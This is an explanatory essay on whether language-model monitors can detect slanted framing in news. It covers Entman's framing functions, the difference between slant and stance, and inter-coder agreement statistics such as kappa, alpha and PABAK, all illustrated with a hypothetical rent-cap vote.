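# Can automated monitors detect slanted framing when human coders disagree?

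## What is slanted framing, and what would a monitor have to detect?

Slanted framing is the tilting of a text towards one side of a dispute through selection, emphasis and wording, without any false statements. Researchers in communication and political science have studied it in news for decades, mostly by training people to read and label articles. More recently, research groups and AI companies have used language models as monitors, which read a news article or a chatbot's answer to a political question and score how far it leans.

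Whether a monitor's scores mean anything depends on what it is designed to detect, and the terminology for this is inconsistent. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and identifies 15 concepts that researchers use for a text's point of view, including frames, stance, sentiment and ideology. It was often unclear how these concepts related to one another.

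### One vote, three reports

Suppose a city council votes 7 to 4 to cap rent increases at 3 percent a year. Three local papers cover the vote, and every sentence in their stories is true.

The first paper's report (the evictions report) opens with a family facing eviction after a rent increase they could not pay. It gives the number of evictions in the city over the past year and quotes a tenants' organiser. The terms of the cap come in the fourth paragraph, and builders' objections get one sentence near the end. The second paper's report (the construction report) opens with a builder who has shelved a block of 200 flats. It gives the fall in building permit applications since the council first discussed the cap, and quotes an economist who expects fewer new homes. Tenants get one sentence near the end. The third paper's report (the bare report) gives only the vote count, the 3 percent limit,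 the buildings it covers and the date it takes effect.

### Entman's four functions

Most work on framing starts from a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says that a writer frames a situation by selecting certain parts of it and making them salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy.

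Framing has four functions. Defining a problem means saying what is going wrong, whom it affects and how much harm it does. Diagnosing a cause means identifying the people or forces behind the problem. Making a moral judgment means evaluating those people or forces and what they have done. Suggesting a remedy means proposing a course of action, usually with a prediction of what it will achieve. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. In that frame, a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

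The three reports on the rent cap come out like this:

| Function | Evictions report | Construction report | Bare report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Tenants are losing their homes | The city will have too few homes | None |
| Cause | Rents rise faster than tenants can pay | The cap makes building less profitable | None |
| Moral judgment | Implied: the family deserved better | None | None |
| Remedy | The cap | Implied: loosen or drop the cap | None |

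The empty cells are not a problem, since Entman allowed that a frame may lack some of the four functions and that many sentences perform none. The cells marked "implied" are harder. The construction report contains no recommendation to drop the cap, but a reader infers that remedy from the problem and the cause. One careful coder would write the remedy down, while another, keeping to the words on the page, would leave the cell blank, and Entman's definition does not settle which is right.

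Salience presents the same difficulty. Entman defined it as making a piece of information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, which writers can do by placing it near the top, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. But he also held that salience depends on both the text and the reader. A single mention in an obscure part of the text can be highly salient to someone whose existing ideas it fits, while another reader can miss an idea the writer stresses. In the evictions report, for example, a builder may remember the one sentence about builders.

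Omission matters as much as emphasis. Entman observed that news coverage of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. The coverage hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. A reader or a monitor with only those articles would have had trouble noticing the gap.

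### Two wordings of one fact, or two different facts

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalence frames state the same fact in logically equivalent ways, such as "seven of the eleven councillors backed the cap" and "four of the eleven did not." Emphasis frames stress different facts about the same issue, as the evictions and construction reports do.

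The classic demonstration of equivalence framing, which Entman retells, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 people would die.

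Equivalence frames look easier for a monitor to detect, because the wording changes while the underlying fact stays the same. But Brugman cites work by Sher and McKenzie showing that two logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. A speaker who says "two-thirds of voters support it" rather than "one-third oppose it" hints at which side they are on. Such pairs are also rare in political news. De Vreese, whose typology many later studies use, argued in *News framing* (2005) that most political and social issues cannot be reduced to two identical scenarios. When Brugman and Burgers reviewed framing experiments, they found that about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. A news monitor will mostly deal with emphasis too, so it has to determine which true facts a fair account would have included and how prominently.

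De Vreese's typology distinguishes issue-specific frames, which belong to one topic, from generic frames, such as conflict, human interest and economic consequences, which appear across topics. A study of American coverage of the federal budget deficit, for example, found four issue-specific frames, "talk", "fight", "impasse" and "crisis". Issue-specific frames capture more detail, but scholars have complained that researchers invent a new set for every study, so results can't be compared. For the rent cap, "tenants priced out" would be an issue-specific frame and "economic consequences" a generic one. It is nearly clear from the first frame alone which side it helps, while the second could help either side or neither.

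### Frame, slant, stance, tone and error

Slant is a tilt towards one side of a dispute. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021), following a later article by Entman, describes slant as framing that favours one side over the other. Slant therefore needs a dispute with sides, but a frame does not. If the bare report included a paragraph calculating that the cap will save the average tenant 40 dollars a month and cost the average landlord the same, it would have an economic frame and still favour nobody. *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023), a survey of research on media bias and framing, notes that framing and political bias can each occur without the other.

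A few words can be enough to slant an article. The 2021 survey describes how the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro used politically charged phrases to build an index of slant for 433 newspapers. Republicans and the newspapers close to them wrote "death tax" where Democrats and the newspapers close to them wrote "estate tax".

Slant can also be unintentional. In *Media framing biases and political power* (2010), Entman argued that framing often favours one side despite journalists' best efforts. He attributed this to the interaction of events, cultural norms, journalistic routines and competing elites' attempts to manage the news. The reporter who wrote the evictions report may simply have found the family first. A monitor for slant therefore does not need to detect motives.

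*Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for political scientists, defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, such as "the council should cap rents". Neither the evictions report nor the construction report answers that proposition, and either reporter might privately agree or disagree with it. An editorial can openly oppose the cap and still present the tenants' case fully.

Tone, which computer scientists usually call sentiment, is how positive or negative the language is. The same guide gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a cheerful tone but a negative stance on Trump. Tone can also differ from slant. The rent reports on evictions and construction are both gloomy but slant in opposite directions, so a monitor that scored gloom would give them similar scores.

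Factual error is the easiest of these to tell apart. If a newspaper misreported the vote as 6 to 5, the council's minutes would show the mistake, which would favour nobody in particular. Framing leaves no such evidence. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Media Bias Detector* that journalists can choose details, context and language without writing anything that "would fail a fact check".

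Whether the bare report can serve as a neutral baseline depends on what a fair report would have contained, and people who disagree about rent caps are likely to disagree about that too. A tenants' organiser might well say that a report on the rent cap that leaves out evictions hides the reason for the vote and helps landlords. Daffara and colleagues remark that sorting texts into biased and unbiased arguably assumes that neutral texts exist. Haider and colleagues make the organiser's point more generally, saying that treating two sides of a question evenly is itself a form of bias when the sides are plainly unequal.

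### How a monitor works

Haider and colleagues run one of the larger monitors now in use, which collects prominent articles from the home pages of major news publishers five times a day. Their released dataset covers more than 140,000 articles from 2024.

The process begins with a codebook of written definitions, rules and examples that specify what to look for. For a language model, the codebook goes into the prompt. Haider and colleagues ask about political lean, which they define as how far an article aligns, openly or implicitly, with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of Republicans or of Democrats. Next they add the article's text, without the publisher's history. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, first writes an analysis of the article's lean and then gives a score from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). Writing the analysis first makes the scores more consistent, and people can check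 the analysis.

Acting on the scores also requires a threshold for deciding which ones to flag. Suppose the evictions report gets −3. An editor receives a warning if the rule is to flag scores three or more points from zero, but not if the threshold is four, even though the text and the model's score are the same. AI companies use much the same arrangement to score their chatbots' answers, and call the model a grader.

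Haider and colleagues decline to give any story or publisher a bias score because, they argue, bias can only be measured from an unbiased reference point, which is generally not available. They considered lean safer to measure, since two readers with opposite opinions on an issue may still agree about which party an article sides with. This is sensible, but an article's party lean is not the same as its slant. GPT-4o tended to code articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even when the articles neither endorsed nor criticised a party. The evictions report might get its −3 partly because it is about tenants. If Democrats on the council had voted on both sides of the cap, it is not obvious what anyone could learn about the report's slant from a party score.

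Reading articles one at a time can also miss slant in how often a paper covers a story and which facts it leaves out. In the eight days before the 2016 election, *The New York Times* ran ten front-page articles touching on Hillary Clinton's private email server. Even if each article was fair, running ten was an editorial choice. To study both kinds of choice, Haider and colleagues group the articles that different publishers ran on the same event and match up their factual sentences. A researcher can then see that one paper gave the eviction figures and another did not, but must still judge whether the second paper should have included them.

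### The labels behind the score

Researchers usually test a monitor by comparing it with human coders, who label texts by following a codebook. In *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) gave university students a codebook with fifteen broad categories, such as "economic", "morality" and "security and defense". The students marked the passages that signalled each category and chose one primary frame for the whole article. This takes judgment, even with definitions. The construction report could go under "economic", which covers costs and benefits, or under "capacity and resources", which covers the availability of physical resources, presumably including homes.

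Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or the same coder twice, give the same label. Researchers usually report it as a statistic, often one that corrects for agreement expected by chance. They can also measure a monitor's reliability by running it repeatedly on the same articles. When Haider and colleagues ran theirs five times on 50 articles, the lean scores had an average correlation of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, and 35 articles got the same score every time.

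Validity is the degree to which labels measure what they are meant to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee it. A program that counted the word "landlord" would give the same result on every run but would be almost useless as a measure of slant. Reliability still bears on validity, however. De Vreese cites four conditions that Cappella and Jamieson set for calling something a news frame. It must have identifiable features, it must be common in actual journalism, researchers must be able to distinguish it reliably from other frames, and other people must recognise it. If trained coders keep failing at the last two, the category may be at fault rather than the coders.

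The gold label is the single label that researchers treat as correct for a text. They may choose it by a vote among coders, by discussion, or by letting a senior person decide. It is supposed to record the ground truth, meaning the correct answer about the text, if there is one. Later in their project, Card and colleagues asked pairs of coders who disagreed on the primary frame to meet and try to reach a consensus, but some pairs still disagreed afterward.

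In one of their examples, two coders independently labelled a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial on immigration. They agreed exactly on which passages used an economic frame, but disagreed on the opening paragraph, which mentions critics of illegal immigration and the policies they want. One coder labelled it "policy prescription" and the other "public opinion". Neither choice seems careless. Card and colleagues attribute some of the variation among their coders to mistakes and misunderstandings, but they think much of it came from valid differences in interpretation that a dataset should preserve.

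A gold label usually does not preserve disagreements between coders. If two of three coders call the evictions report slanted, the majority vote makes "slanted" the gold label. A monitor that answers "not slanted" then loses a point, even though a trained coder gave the same answer after reading the same text under the same codebook. If the majority overlooked something, a monitor that also overlooks it is not penalized.

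Haider and colleagues tested their monitor against three doctoral students in communication. The students' scores for lean correlated with one another at 0.756 on average, and the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.800. That may be good enough for sorting articles by party, but the researchers hold that many contentious issues have no objective, or even shared, ground truth about bias. A monitor's accuracy is usually its rate of agreement with labels on which people disagreed, and that rate alone doesn't show which mismatches were mistakes.

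## How is agreement between coders measured, and what do the numbers leave out?

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two coders give the same label. If two people label the same 100 articles "slanted" or "not slanted" and match on 80, their agreement is 80 percent. The figure is easy to compute and understand, but it includes matches that would happen by chance. Two people who chose their labels by tossing coins would match on about 50 of the articles.

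Coders match by chance more often in some studies than in others, which makes raw percentages of agreement hard to compare. Artstein and Poesio give two reasons for this in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. The first is the number of categories. Coders who choose at random match half the time with two equally likely labels, but only a third of the time with three. The second is how evenly the labels are spread. If two coders choose randomly between two labels, but each picks the same one 95 percent of the time, they will match on 90.5 percent of texts.

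### Correcting for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two coders who sort texts into unordered categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa divides the coders' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. To find chance agreement, a researcher multiplies the two coders' rates of using each label and adds up the products.

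Suppose each coder calls 50 of the 100 articles slanted. By chance, they would both say "slanted" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of articles and both say "not slanted" on another 25 percent, so chance agreement is 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose slant is rarer. Both coders say yes to 5 articles and no to 75, and each says yes to 10 more that the other marks no. They still agree on 80 articles, but each coder now says yes to 15 and no to 85, so chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and kappa is 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22.

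Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the coders' labels and reassigned them to the articles at random. For two coders and a yes/no question, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, simplifies alpha to 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁), where n is the total number of labels (200 in the example), d is the number of articles on which the coders differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. The formula gives 0.60 for the first case and 0.22 for the second, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

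Alpha is more useful when the data are messier, because it works for any number of coders, for coders who skipped some articles, and for ordered scales, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one. On a scale from −5 to +5, the interval version of alpha squares the distance between two scores, so −3 against −4 counts as 1 and −3 against +3 counts as 36. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example close to slant, in which five coders read up to 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how each article portrayed the challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Alpha was 0.48 when the researchers treated the four ratings as unrelated categories and 0.76 when they treated them as ranks, because most disagreements were by only one rank.

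Haider and colleagues compared their coders' lean scores using correlation, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together rather than whether they match. If one coder scores every article two points further right than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

Kappa and alpha can also differ when one coder sees more slant than the other. If one coder in the first case had said yes to 60 articles and the other to 40, with all 20 disagreements running the same way, chance agreement would fall to 0.48 and kappa would rise to 0.62, while alpha would stay at 0.60. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious defect in kappa, because a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability and should not improve the score. Artstein and Poesio think the complaint is overstated and the gap usually small, but they too recommend alpha or a similar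 coefficient for judging reliability. Kappa remains common for two coders and simple categories, and alpha is the usual choice for anything more complicated. Studies should report percent agreement alongside one of them.

### When slant is rare

Artstein and Poesio argue that the drop from 0.60 to 0.22 is justified, though many researchers have found it paradoxical because the coders agreed on 80 articles both times. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, coders can agree often without doing so. Their agreement on the rare category tests whether they can. In the second case, each coder called 15 articles slanted, but they agreed on only 5 of them. When the rare label is rare enough, kappa is close to the fraction of one coder's rare labels that the other coder shares.

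A coder who labeled all 100 articles "not slanted" without reading any of them would agree with each of the real coders on 85 articles, more than the two real coders agreed on.

| | Slant common | Slant rare | Slant rare, one coder idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The last row is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which some researchers prefer when a category is rare. It fixes chance agreement at one half, whatever labels the coders used. For a yes/no question, it equals twice the percent agreement, minus one, so it is 0.60 in both of the original cases and 0.70 for the idle coder.

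With two categories, PABAK is the same as S, a statistic from 1954, so the objections to S also apply to it. Hayes and Krippendorff object that rarely used categories inflate S. Artstein and Poesio argue that researchers can estimate the spread of categories from the labels. They therefore reject the usual defence of S, that researchers who don't know the true spread in advance should assume an even one. For a yes/no question, PABAK is also just percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information.

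*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 246,000 articles on the Russo-Ukrainian war from eleven outlets in five countries. A language model labelled each article for nine frames, such as "security", "economy" and "morality". To check the scheme, two experts independently labelled a sample of 200 articles, answering yes or no for every frame. They agreed on 85.7 percent of these judgments, for an average PABAK of 0.71. PABAK was highest for "public opinion", at 0.87, and lowest for "politics", at 0.48.

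Mohanty and colleagues chose PABAK because most frames are absent from most articles, which they say makes kappa too pessimistic. In about 66 percent of judgments, both experts said a frame was absent. The choice may not matter much on average, since kappa is around 0.64 if the nine frames are pooled and the disagreements are assumed to split evenly. But it could matter a great deal for a single frame. The experts agreed on 87.3 percent of articles for "morality", which gives a PABAK of 0.75. If both had found the frame in the same 40 percent of articles, kappa would be 0.74. If both had found it in the same 3 percent, kappa would be 0.25, and the experts would have disagreed about most of the articles in which either saw moral framing. The model found that frame extremely rarely in the corpus as a whole.

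PABAK is a fair summary of how often two coders give the same answer, but someone who wants to use a monitor to find the few slanted articles in a large set needs to know whether a second coder would pick the same ones. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts (both coders yes, both no, only the first yes, and only the second yes), from which a reader can compute any of these statistics.

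### Where the thresholds come from

By custom, coding with an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 is good enough for tentative conclusions. Both thresholds come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a remark there that, in the field, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below that level. Computational linguists adopted the rule in the 1990s, applied it to kappa as well, and used it for training and testing software, which has little to do with correlating two variables.

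Krippendorff himself offered the lower figure very cautiously, and in 2004 he called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, which counts 0.6 to 0.8 as "substantial". A kappa of 0.65 can therefore count as substantial agreement in medicine while being too low for a tentative conclusion in another field. Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". Mohanty and colleagues set their own threshold at a PABAK of 0.69, the exact score of their "security" frame, and recommended the frames above it for fine-grained analysis. The customary thresholds were not meant for PABAK, which can reach 0.70 without any reading, as the example of the idle coder shows.

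Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether coding meets a minimum standard. In the election example, where alpha was 0.76, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 95 percent chance that the true value was below 0.80 but only about a 1 percent chance that it was below 0.70. The coding would fail a minimum of 0.80 but comfortably pass one of 0.70. They say the choice of minimum should depend on the research problem.

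A threshold also doesn't take into account the pattern of the disagreements, and Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to test how much that matters. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. They then tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network did better than the test against corrupted labels indicated, even at low values of kappa, because the mistakes had no pattern for it to learn. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its score against the corrupted labels. If the underlying relationship was weak, this could make the network look better than it was even with kappa above 0.80.

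The equivalent for slant would be coders who tend to mark any article about evictions as slanted. They might agree well with one another, and a monitor that learned to do the same would score well against their labels.

### Two ways to raise the figure

A research team whose coders fall short of an agreement threshold can merge categories. Percent agreement then rises or stays the same, because merging can remove disagreements but not create them. Kappa, however, can rise or fall. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks (questions that confirm something). They agree on 88, for a kappa of 0.80. Merging requests with checks raises agreement to 94 percent and kappa to 0.88. Merging statements with requests also raises agreement to 94 percent, but kappa falls to 0.74, because a large majority of the utterances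 are now in one category and the coders' disagreements about checks count for more.

Merging categories can be sensible. Mohanty and colleagues suggest combining "policy" and "politics", which their experts often confused. But a team that tries several mergers and reports the one with the highest agreement has chosen its categories to raise the score. A three-way scale of left, neutral and right may reach an agreement score of 0.80 where an eleven-point scale did not, but it no longer distinguishes slight slant from blatant slant.

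The team can also let its coders discuss their disagreements. Suppose the pair for whom slant was rare, with a kappa of 0.22, meet to discuss the 20 articles on which they split and then code the set again. If they now agree on 16 of the 20, calling half of these slanted and half not, their agreement rises to 96 percent and their kappa to 0.84, although the codebook has not changed. A third coder who was not at the meeting would probably have as much trouble with those articles as the first two did before it.

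An agreement figure is supposed to indicate whether other people, with only the written instructions, would produce the same data. Krippendorff therefore warns, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, that agreement is "deceptively higher" when coders discuss how to read their instructions or settle doubts by consensus. When Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared language models with human coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, they kept their coders from discussing hard cases because discussion could have given the coders a shared understanding that was missing from the codebook, and so unavailable to the models.

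Discussion among coders is still a good way to find problems in a codebook. Researchers can use what they learn to revise the rules, then have coders apply them separately and measure agreement on articles that nobody has discussed.

### The cases left over

Even careful teams have some disagreements. According to *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015), researchers usually revise the categories and retrain the coders until agreement reaches an accepted level, around 70 to 80 percent in most fields. They then ignore the remaining disagreement and have one person code each of the other documents, let coders negotiate their differences informally, or average the labels.

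How a team resolves disagreements between coders can determine its findings. Among the 100 articles where slant was rare, a team that counts an article as slanted only when both coders say so will report that 5 percent are slanted, while a team that counts it when either coder says so will report 25 percent. Kappa is 0.22 for both teams because they compute it before resolving the disagreements.

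Grimmer and colleagues focus mainly on this kind of result, the share of documents in a category, and show that coders' mistakes need not cancel out. In one of their examples, adapted here to slant, 70 of 100 articles are slanted. A coder who is right 80 percent of the time about both kinds of article misses 14 slanted ones and wrongly adds 6 others, for a total of 62. A second coder, who is right 90 percent of the time, misses 7 and wrongly adds 3, for a total of 66. The average is 64, below the true 70. Coding more articles would not help, because the larger group would still lose more articles to error than it gains.

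If two coders agree on 80 percent of documents, their average accuracy is at most 90 percent. They reach that maximum if they are right whenever they agree and one of them is right whenever they differ. With three or more categories, agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because the coders could agree on 80 percent of documents and both be wrong about every document, including the ones they label differently.

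They propose replacing the single estimate with a range that allows for coder error. They applied this to 121 news stories that two coders had sorted for a study of how the media cover income inequality. The coders agreed on 88 percent of the stories, which is better agreement than most fields require. One coder put 12 percent of the stories in the "inequality" category, and the other put 11 percent. On the optimistic assumption that the coders were as accurate as their agreement permits, the true share was between 7 and 12 percent. Allowing for the small sample as well widened the range to between 0 and 19 percent.

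The method assumes, among other things, that each coder is equally accurate in every category. That is doubtful for slant, since a coder may spot it easily in one direction and overlook it in the other. In a simulation where that assumption failed, the range contained the true share only 65 percent of the time. The argument about bias also holds only if there is a true share. Grimmer and colleagues reply that if coders just read the codebook differently, the range still shows how much the result depends on whose reading one adopts. That interpretation seems more useful for slant.

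They also criticize gold labels settled by a professor or a group discussion. Such labels may be better than the originals, but nobody else can apply the reasoning behind them because it was never written down.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

A codebook could have a single rule, that a report on the rent cap is slanted if it quotes more people on one side than on the other. Coders would only have to count, so alpha would be close to 1. The evictions report, which quotes a tenants' organiser and no builder, would count as slanted. If its reporter added a one-sentence quote from a builder at the end, it would count as balanced, even though the family in the opening, the eviction figures and the order of facts hadn't changed. The rule reliably measures how evenly a report quotes people, but it isn't a valid measure of slant.

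Nakamura and colleagues think reliability and validity are inherently in tension in text coding, because rules that leave room for judgment match the researcher's concept more closely but lead to more disagreement. A team under pressure to reach 0.80 therefore has a reason to shift towards measuring whatever is easy to count.

High agreement can mislead even without a mechanical rule. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Kang, Thorson and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Embracing Dialectic Intersubjectivity* that coders of political texts who share an outlook may settle on one reading and miss others that are equally valid. They write that such a consensus can be "reliably invalid". For example, three graduate students from one department might agree more closely about which reports on the rent cap are slanted than a panel that included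 landlords.

Krippendorff lists consistency within coders, consistency between coders, and accuracy, which is whether the answers match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but he notes that such standards rarely exist, and that where one does, there is little left to code. Kappa and alpha measure only consistency between coders, which researchers need only a second coder to test.

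## How well do trained coders agree about frames?

In recent collections of labelled news, trained coders have mostly scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha when deciding which frames a text uses, but far lower when marking the exact words that carry a frame. Agreement in much of the older literature is unknown because researchers published too little about it. In *What's in a Frame?*, Matthes reviewed 131 framing studies from communication journals between 1990 and 2005 and counted insufficient reporting of reliability among the field's problems.

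### How a frame gets into a codebook

Each frame in a codebook needs a name, a definition and some examples, but researchers first have to decide which frames to include. Some read a sample of articles and write down the frames they notice. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, complain that researchers who do this rarely explain how they derived their list from the articles, and so risk finding "researcher frames, not media frames". Other researchers take their frames from earlier studies, which makes results easier to compare, but coders can miss a frame that is new to the issue.

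In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) developed the fifteen categories that the Media Frames Corpus later used. They brainstormed categories that might suit any policy issue, tried them on random samples of newspaper stories, television news, blog posts and tweets, and revised them. Then they collected criticism from colleagues and at conferences, and tested the list again. To check that nothing important was missing, they counted how often coders chose "other" as the primary frame. Coders did so for at most 1.5 percent of stories on immigration, smoking or same-sex marriage.

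So coders could place nearly every story in some category, but two coders might not choose the same one, because the definitions overlap. "Economic" includes costs to a family, while "quality of life" includes a policy's effects on people's wealth and access to resources. The family in the evictions report, who lost their home after a rent increase, fits both.

The categories are also broad by design, so that researchers can nest narrower frames inside them. For example, Boydstun and colleagues' "morality" category includes both the argument that the country should open its doors to people in need and the argument that immigrants weaken its moral fibre. Two coders who label both arguments "morality" agree perfectly, but their labels don't show which way either argument leans.

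Boydstun and colleagues have coders judge that separately. They call this judgment tone, although it is closer to slant, because coders decide whether advocates for immigrants would be pleased or upset to see the article. The answer depends on whose reaction the researchers choose. An article that praises authorised immigrants by contrast with undocumented ones is neutral under their rule, but would be negative if the coder took the viewpoint of the undocumented. "Neutral" also covers both articles whose positive and negative parts balance and articles that take no view, so a carefully balanced report on the rent cap would get the same label as the bare report.

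### Questions, categories and elements

Researchers can also choose how much judgment to leave to the coder. Semetko and Valkenburg left fairly little in *Framing European Politics*, a study of Dutch news in the spring of 1997. They wrote twenty yes/no questions about five generic frames: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. Coders answered, for instance, whether a story mentioned financial losses or gains, or whether one party reproached another. The researchers dropped two questions whose answers did not correlate well with the rest. A story's score for a frame was the share of that frame's remaining questions answered yes.

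In a test on 100 stories, four coders agreed on between 92 and 100 percent of answers to each question. Semetko and Valkenburg acknowledge that yes/no answers tend to produce high agreement but make the measurement cruder. The percentages also include agreement by chance. The average score for morality was only 0.02, and two coders who each said yes to a random 2 percent of stories would agree 96 percent of the time.

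A later study, *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), gives a better idea of how much agreement this design can produce. Frermann, Li and colleagues adapted the questions for British and American articles on climate change and trained four coders with backgrounds in the social and political sciences. On the thirteen questions they kept, pairs of coders agreed 78 percent of the time on average, and alpha was 0.52. So simple questions do not guarantee agreement in the nineties, perhaps because some of them still require judgment. Whether a story mentions costs is close to a matter of fact, but readers can differ over whether its adjectives or personal vignettes "generate feelings of outrage".

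The yes/no design also doesn't record which way a story is slanted. The evictions report and the construction report both mention financial losses, put a human face on the issue (a family in one, a builder in the other) and refer to two sides, so they would get nearly the same scores.

The fifteen categories leave more to the coder's judgment. Coders have to weigh everything in an article to choose its primary frame, and two careful coders may weigh the same article differently. But researchers can use the categories to compare coverage of smoking with coverage of immigration, and can go back to the marked passages behind a label. Frermann and colleagues object that research using such categories focuses on local emphasis and neglects the story as a whole, including who causes the problem and who might solve it.

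Matthes and Kohring proposed that coders record specific features of each article instead of looking for whole frames. Their method starts from Entman's four functions. Coders record an article's topic, its main actor, whom it credits with benefits and blames for risks, which benefits and risks it mentions, and whether it judges its subject positively or negatively. A statistical procedure called cluster analysis then groups articles that have similar combinations of these features, and the researchers interpret each group as a frame.

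They tried this on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology. For 1992 to 1996, they found three groups of articles. They named the largest "economic prospect". It contained 38 percent of the articles and combined economic topics with business actors and benefits to the economy. For 1997 to 2001, the years after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep, they found six groups. One was a new and mostly critical frame about genetically modified food, which they found without anyone having to predict it in advance.

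Coders using this method do not know which frame they are helping to identify, so their expectations have less influence on the result. The smaller judgments should also be easier to agree on. Two coders reached an average agreement of 0.80 across variables, but on only ten articles. Matthes and Kohring acknowledge that they have shifted the reliability problem to the elements without fully solving it.

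The method also moves some of the judgment to the end of the process, when researchers decide how many groups to accept and what to call them. They had difficulty interpreting one group, which contained a quarter of the later articles, because it had no causal attributions and hardly any moral evaluation. The method is also awkward for monitoring individual articles. In the "economic prospect" group, 37 percent of articles contained a negative judgment of biotechnology, so a monitor learns rather little about an article from knowing that it belongs to the group.

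### The Media Frames Corpus

Card and colleagues applied the fifteen categories to thousands of American newspaper articles, under conditions they describe as less than ideal. Nineteen undergraduates did the coding, eight of them in more than one stage. Turnover was high, and the guidelines kept changing. Each coder received about 100 articles per round. Between rounds, the researchers changed which coders shared articles, making it harder for any pair to develop its own way of coding.

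In the first stage, the students coded about 4,000 articles on immigration and another 4,000 on smoking. Only about 500 articles on each issue went to more than one coder, and the students heard little about how well they agreed. In the second stage, at least two students coded each of about 6,300 articles on same-sex marriage. The researchers now held weekly meetings to tell coders their agreement levels and which pairs of categories they often disagreed about.

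The third stage returned to immigration, with more settled guidelines and more detailed feedback. The two students met to discuss their disagreements about the primary frame, whereas in 2014 the team had planned for a more experienced "master" coder to settle them.

Agreement on the primary frame was significantly higher in the third stage than in the first for the same immigration articles, even though only one student had worked on both stages. This suggests that different groups of students can learn to apply the codebook with similar success. But, as Card and colleagues note, this was not a controlled experiment, and the guidelines, feedback and coders had all changed. Same-sex marriage was the hardest of the three issues to code, despite the weekly meetings. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) reports that alpha for the primary frame never exceeded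 0.70.

Agreement about passages was much lower. Alpha averaged 0.08 for same-sex marriage, 0.16 for immigration in the first stage, 0.20 for immigration in the third and 0.23 for smoking. Students could mark stretches of any length, and one marked an average of 3.4 passages per article while another marked 10.

Part of the problem is the statistic Card and colleagues used for passages, a version of alpha that squares the length of any text marked by only one coder. In the *Denver Post* editorial on immigration, for example, both coders marked the same frame, cultural identity, in the same sentence. One marked only the words "cultural make-up", while the other started about 50 characters earlier, which adds 2,500 to the measured disagreement. Card and colleagues consider the measure arguably too harsh, since their codebook offered little guidance on where a passage should begin or end.

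Another difference in the editorial has more to do with meaning. Both coders labelled a passage about immigrants' use of public services as economic, but only one also labelled part of it "capacity and resources". The passage says that immigration increases the number of students and health care recipients, which could be a point about cost, about crowded services, or both.

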